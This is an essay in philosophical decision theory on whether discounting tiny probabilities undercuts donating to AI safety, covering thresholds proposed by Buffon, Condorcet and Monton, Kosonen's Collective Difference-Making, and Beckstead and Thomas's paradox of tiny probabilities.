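The value of a long, safe future counts toward a donor's decision only in proportion to her chance of helping to bring it about. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimates, a $10,000 gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so. The chance is still only about 1 in 37 million if the world faces twenty model generations, each with a 2% hazard. People who favor probability discounting might treat both chances as zero, no matter how much is at stake.

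### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen calls this objection the No Difference Argument. According to this argument, one person is so unlikely to change whether an existential catastrophe happens that she should ignore the possibility and spend her money on something more certain, such as bednets.

Probability discounting supports the No Difference conclusion only if a donor ignores improbable *differences* rather than improbable outcomes. If she ignores only improbable outcomes, an AI catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% is still likely enough for her to count, so she also counts the tiny reduction that her gift makes in that probability.

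Baseline State Discounting is a rule of this kind. The donor compares each option separately with doing nothing, and sorts the possible states of the world by what the option would change. She drops every state whose probability is below her threshold. Then she picks the option with the highest expected value in the remaining states, and uses the dropped states only to break ties.

| | Catastrophe either way | Gift makes the difference | No catastrophe either way |
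|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | about 99.9% |
| Give to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Without the middle column, giving to AI safety has the same results as doing nothing. Kosonen assumes for simplicity that the same money spent on bednets would certainly save two lives, so the donor should buy bednets.

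Whether the middle column can be ignored depends on the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, because he thought reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought that difference would not worry anyone.

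Monton (2019) defends the view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and considers the threshold "subjective within reason". His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that will not happen.

The $10,000 gift's chance of making a difference is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but above Monton's. On the same estimates, a five-cent gift to AI safety would reach Monton's threshold (own calculation). A person can therefore accept probability discounting at Monton's threshold and still reject the No Difference Argument for AI.

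### How large a gift would have to be

A gift's chance of even delaying a catastrophe, δR, can't exceed its proportional cut, δ. If δ is below the threshold, that chance stays below it however long the series of events. For the $10,000 gift, δ is 1 in 10 million, so no number of model generations could raise the donor's chance to Condorcet's threshold.

The table shows the smallest gift that would reach each threshold, assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk and that the reduction is proportional to the gift.

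| Threshold | Total risk 0.1% | Total risk 5% | Total risk 33% | Catastrophe otherwise certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $200 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | $14 million | $2.1 million | $690,000 |

(Own calculation, for the chance of at least delaying a catastrophe.)

Repetition can determine whether a larger donor's chance of changing the final outcome passes Condorcet's test. A $10 million gift has a δ of 1 in 10,000. Suppose there are twenty generations, each with a hazard of 2%. If the gift pays for research that works at only one of them, the donor's chance is about 1 in 730,000, which fails the test. If the research works at all twenty, her chance is about 1 in 37,000, which passes (own calculation).

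### Dividing up the ways to make a difference

The figure of 1 in 37,000 is the sum of the probabilities of making the difference in each of twenty generations. A discounter might treat these as separate states, each with a probability of 1 in 730,000, and ignore all twenty. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem. Every state is improbable enough to ignore if the states are described in enough detail, and it is hard to say which description is right.

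One answer is to group together all the states in which an option has equally valuable results. This is not enough to support the No Difference Argument, because AI catastrophes at different dates would differ in value and so fall into different groups. A donor could have a high probability of preventing some catastrophe and still ignore each group as too improbable.

Grouping by value can also lead people to choose an option that is plainly worse. Kosonen imagines two space programs that cost the same and might extend humanity's future. The table shows how many billions of years humanity would survive.

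| Event | Probability | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| D | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Program 1 does better in event B and equally well in all the others. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%. Program 1's chance of five billion years is exactly 2%, so the discounter ignores events B and C and calculates an expected future of about 1.03 billion years. With Program 2, she ignores only event C, because event B now yields two billion years, an outcome with a total chance of 4%. Her expected future is then 1.04 billion years, so she chooses Program 2.

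She can avoid this by comparing the options directly with each other, but then her preferences may form a cycle. Suppose that the threshold is 2% and the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. Bednets save two lives and don't change the risk. A pure AI safety project cuts the risk to 3%, while a mixed project cuts it to 4% and saves one life. The pure project beats bednets because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. Bednets beat the mixed project because a difference of one point is too small to count and they save more lives. But the mixed project beats the pure one because it saves a life and the difference in risk is again only one point.

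The thresholds in both examples are unrealistically high, as Kosonen says. Lower thresholds would produce the same conflicts with smaller probabilities.

### Ignoring one event at a time

Buffon's example also has a problem, because the daily risk accumulates. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year and a 31% chance within ten years (own calculation). He may be right to ignore the risk on any given day, but he should account for it in long-term plans, such as by making a will.

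The same thing can happen with AI. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard peaks at 1.20 a month, or about 1 in 36,500 a minute. A developer who decided every minute whether to continue, and used Buffon's threshold, would ignore the danger every time, even though the risk of catastrophe would add up to 75% (own calculation).

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised this kind of objection in 2016 to Nicholas Smith's view that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Isaacs argued that this view would allow someone to take an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward, because a person can build up a risk of any size from risks that are each small enough to ignore.

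Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, find a similar problem in risk regulation, where a *de minimis* risk is one small enough to ignore. They first argue that no single threshold suits every case. A 1 in a trillion risk of death seems negligible, but if 10²⁰ people each faced it, about 100 million would die (own calculation). The threshold therefore has to depend on how many people are exposed.

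That leaves the regulator with a dilemma. Suppose a chemical is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in a large country. If each town judges only its own risk, every town can call the risk negligible, even though someone will almost certainly die. If the regulator judges the risk to the whole population over time, she has to predict the chemical's long-run effects and which other chemicals people will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no ordinary decision-maker can do that, so ignoring small risks would not save the regulator any work.

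A hazard model can help us judge whether the probability is too small to count, because it adds up the risk over a whole series of generations or deployments. But it covers only the events the modeler thought to include, and nobody knows how long the series will be.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. A risk analyst who ignored that possibility would have to rank the paints equally, although the safer one is obviously better. Using small probabilities to break ties solves this case, but not one where the safer paint costs a cent more, because the paints are then no longer tied.

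Another way to rescue the idea is to define negligible risks by how abnormal the event would be instead of how improbable. Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) has proposed this, and Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against it in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). Abnormality may not help a donor decide about AI, because many people who fear an AI takeover think it is what would normally happen if developers built a powerful enough system without solving alignment.

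### Judging one person's choices together

In reply to the problem of repeated risks, Nicholas Smith and Monton say that a person should judge similar choices together, and should not discount the risk if the total probability is above the threshold. The developer who decides every minute would then have to consider all 18 months at once, and a 75% risk is far too large to ignore. Kosonen points out that this reply assumes rational people can commit now to what they will choose later.

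This is a good answer for a developer, whose choices create the risk, but it helps a donor much less. Although the total risk across twenty generations is 33%, she removes only one ten-millionth of each generation's hazard. Judging all twenty together raises her chance of changing the final outcome from about 1 in 730 million for one generation to 1 in 37 million, which is still about 250 times too small to meet Condorcet's threshold (own calculation).

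She could also judge all her own gifts together. If she gives $10,000 every year for 40 years, her combined δ is 4 in a million. With a total risk of 33%, her chance of at least delaying a catastrophe is about 1 in 750,000. Even if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, her chance would be 1 in 250,000, which is below Condorcet's threshold (own calculation). The combined probability from one person's choices may therefore be too small to count, however she groups them.

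### Judging many people's choices together

Kosonen's main reply to the No Difference Argument is to consider different people's choices together. In her first example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to use. Suppose there are 100,000 systems with independent chances of 1 in 20,000. If all the operators try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3% (own calculation). But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold will ignore her chance of success and avoid the cost by not using her system. If all the operators do this, the asteroid will almost certainly hit.

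The philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas. Each person does better by a theory's standards by acting a certain way, but if everyone acts that way, they together do worse by the same standards. Unlike ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, these cases don't require anyone to be selfish. The operators could all care equally about everyone and accept the same moral theory, and they would still let the asteroid hit.

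People often answer similar puzzles about voting by appealing to expected benefits. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but if it did, it would affect millions of people. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can't use this answer, since she counts the chance of deciding the election as zero.

Kosonen argues that a discounter can avoid these dilemmas only by accepting *Collective Difference-Making*, which means considering other people's choices and asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The discounter might do this by choosing a threshold so low that the dilemmas don't arise, or by reasoning as if she faced everyone's choices herself, one after another. The second approach extends Smith and Monton's reply from one person to many.

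For AI safety, the relevant group might be everyone who contributes to a $1 billion program. Together, their gifts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which Kosonen considers non-negligible. The table uses estimates from her thesis to compare this program with programs against two other dangers.

| Program | Cost | Chance that the whole program prevents a catastrophe | Chance for one $10,000 gift |
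|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

(Own calculation for the whole pandemic and asteroid programs.)

The AI program passes Condorcet's threshold but fails Buffon's. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, the program's chance is 1 in 2,000 and it passes both. The other two programs fail both, so grouping people doesn't justify every attempt to prevent extinction. Kosonen allows for this when she says people may be unable to affect some existential risks even together.

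### Why the group's chance might matter to one person

It needs some explanation why a donor should care about the group's probability when she controls only her own gift. Kosonen considers several reasons.

One argument is that groups, like individuals, can have reasons to act. If the operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, each may have a reason to do her part, even if they have never coordinated and never will.

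Nefsky's view that a person can help to cause an outcome without making the difference might also apply. But Kosonen is unsure that Nefsky would apply it to the asteroid case, where each system has a small chance of succeeding whatever the others do. Nefsky has written that this kind of case does not seem to her to be one of collective harm. AI safety may fit her view better, at least where a result depends on whether enough people contribute.

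Rule-consequentialists think people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule of working to reduce existential risk would presumably have better results than a rule of leaving it to chance.

Evidential decision theory offers a different reason. On this theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen, even if the act doesn't cause everything it is evidence for. If many people reason as the donor does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too. This argument applies only to the extent that others are similar to her, and most donors to AI safety probably won't change their plans in step with one another. Someone who thinks only the causal effects of her own gift matter has no reason to count the other gifts at all.

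### Problems with counting the group

Kosonen acknowledges that Collective Difference-Making leaves unclear who belongs to the group. Small children, animals, future generations, aliens and AI systems might all count as agents who face small probabilities. One could include only the people who share a project, but then they might be in an Each-We Dilemma with everyone outside the project.

In her second asteroid example, asteroids are heading for many planets, and each planet has a single defense system with a tiny chance of working. If the inhabitants of every planet use their system, at least one planet will probably survive. If they consider only their own planet's chance, none of them try, and all the planets are lost.

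Including the other planets also creates a problem, because what people should do here then depends on the choices facing agents on planets they can't affect. This violates separability, the principle that events far beyond someone's influence shouldn't change which of her options is better. And if the group includes enough agents, almost no probability will be small enough to discount, so the threshold will have almost no effect.

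A donor also can't know how many other people face similar choices. Kosonen describes an odd case in which someone thinks there is a tiny probability that countless agents do. Ignoring that possibility seems right because the group is then small, but taking it seriously also seems right because the group is then enormous.

The people's chances also have to be sufficiently independent. If a million people each pay the same stranger who promises a magical reward, the group's chance of a reward is no better than one person's, because either the stranger has magical powers or he doesn't. Safety research can have the same problem. Suppose thousands of donors fund a method that works only if some assumption about future AI is true, and the assumption has a 1 in a million chance of being true. The group's chance of success is then at most 1 in a million, however much they give.

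Utilitarians have a further reason to object, because they judge an option by the wellbeing it could produce, and the group's probability is not part of that. If two donors' gifts would have exactly the same effects with the same probabilities, but only one donor belongs to a large group, Collective Difference-Making could imply that only that donor should give. A utilitarian who compares the results of each donor's own options finds no difference. Evidential decision theory would let her count the other donors' gifts to the extent that her choice is evidence of theirs, and she could also judge rules instead of acts. Otherwise, to treat the two donors differently, she would have to care about something besides wellbeing.

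Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not these problems have solutions. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, the donor should consider the whole program, which has a non-negligible chance of success. If it isn't, probability discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas and is itself implausible. The second half is less convincing, because a discounter could accept that her theory sometimes works out badly for groups and still think the alternatives are worse. She would then have to say that the operators were right to let the asteroid hit, which is hard to accept but not contradictory.

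### A year of research shared by 10,000 people

Some people can have a much larger effect than a $10,000 donor, and Kosonen mentions that working directly on existential risk may give a person a non-negligible chance of making a difference. In Gan's scenario, for example, a year of safety research before the takeoff multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36, which raises the chance of survival from 25% to 61% if we ignore the small risk during that year. If 10,000 people did this research and shared the effect equally, each would add about 0.0036 percentage points, or 1 in 28,000 (own calculation; the number of people is an assumption).

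That passes Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. With fewer than about 3,600 people, each person's share would pass both thresholds, and with more than about 52,000, it would pass neither (own calculation).

One person's chance of making a difference can be lower than an equal share, which is an average. If one of the 10,000 did not take part and the amount of learning fell in proportion, the chance of survival would fall by about 1 in 32,000. But in Gan's model, a 1% change in the computing power used for safety changes the speed of learning by only 0.25%. If the same is true of people's effort, the person's chance of making a difference is about 1 in 130,000, just above Condorcet's threshold (own calculation).

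The example also depends on the scenario's high risk. If the total risk were 5% instead of 75%, the same year of research would raise survival from 95% to 98.2%. Each person's equal share would be about 1 in 310,000, which meets neither threshold (own calculation).

These results do not depend on the risk being spread over a series. If the whole 75% risk came from one event, and the year's research lowered it by the same proportion, survival would rise to 73% and each share would be about 1 in 21,000 (own calculation). The probability is larger than the $10,000 donor's because the danger is greater and each person does a much larger part of the work.

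### Doing without a threshold

Someone who simply maximizes expected value doesn't have to decide whether 1 in 130,000 is too small to count, how to divide up the states, whether to judge the events together, or who belongs to her group. She values the gift in proportion to its chance of preventing a catastrophe, so halving that chance halves the gift's value.

The philosopher Michael Zhao argues for this approach in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Each moral decision is part of a longer series, and he argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a series in which they always chose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive for someone who supports many different causes with moderate chances of success, because the results of many separate choices tend to average out. It is less persuasive for the donor who gives to AI safety for 40 years,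 because her gifts all aim to prevent the same kind of catastrophe and will almost certainly never make the difference.

The problem with expected-value reasoning is clearest when the probabilities are extremely small. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

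This is a hazard series with a 0.1% hazard at each of 50,000 events. The cumulative hazard is 50, which leaves almost no chance of survival, even though each trade multiplied the prize by ten.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept a *reckless* theory, under which any sure benefit is worse than a chance of a large enough one, however tiny that chance is. The second is to accept a *timid* theory, under which a tiny drop in a benefit's probability sometimes outweighs an enormous increase in its size. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

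Probability discounting and the view that value has an upper limit are both timid. A person who believes in a limit doesn't need a probability threshold. If the limit is high enough for the future to be worth more than 25 billion present lives, the $10,000 gift to AI safety could still do more good on average than bednets.

But every timid theory can make a person's choices depend on distant events. Suppose one option offers her a trillion times as many good lives as the other, with a trillion times the probability. Considering only what she can affect, she should clearly choose it. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory can reverse this choice because other lives might exist in a galaxy she can never reach. So a discounter who rejects Collective Difference-Making because it violates separability still faces the same problem.

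Reckless theories have trouble with infinite rewards. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, explains that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinitely long good life, however small, to a guaranteed good life of any finite length. Francis also describes a game in which the player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the player's years of life double with every head. A reckless person has to value this game above any fixed number of years, and therefore above every outcome it could actually produce.

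A donor deciding about AI safety doesn't face anything this extreme. Her 1 in 10 billion chance is about 500 billion times larger than the chance left by the devil's last ticket (own calculation). But if she gives only because she maximizes expected value, and thinks there is no limit to how valuable the future could be, she would have to take that ticket too.
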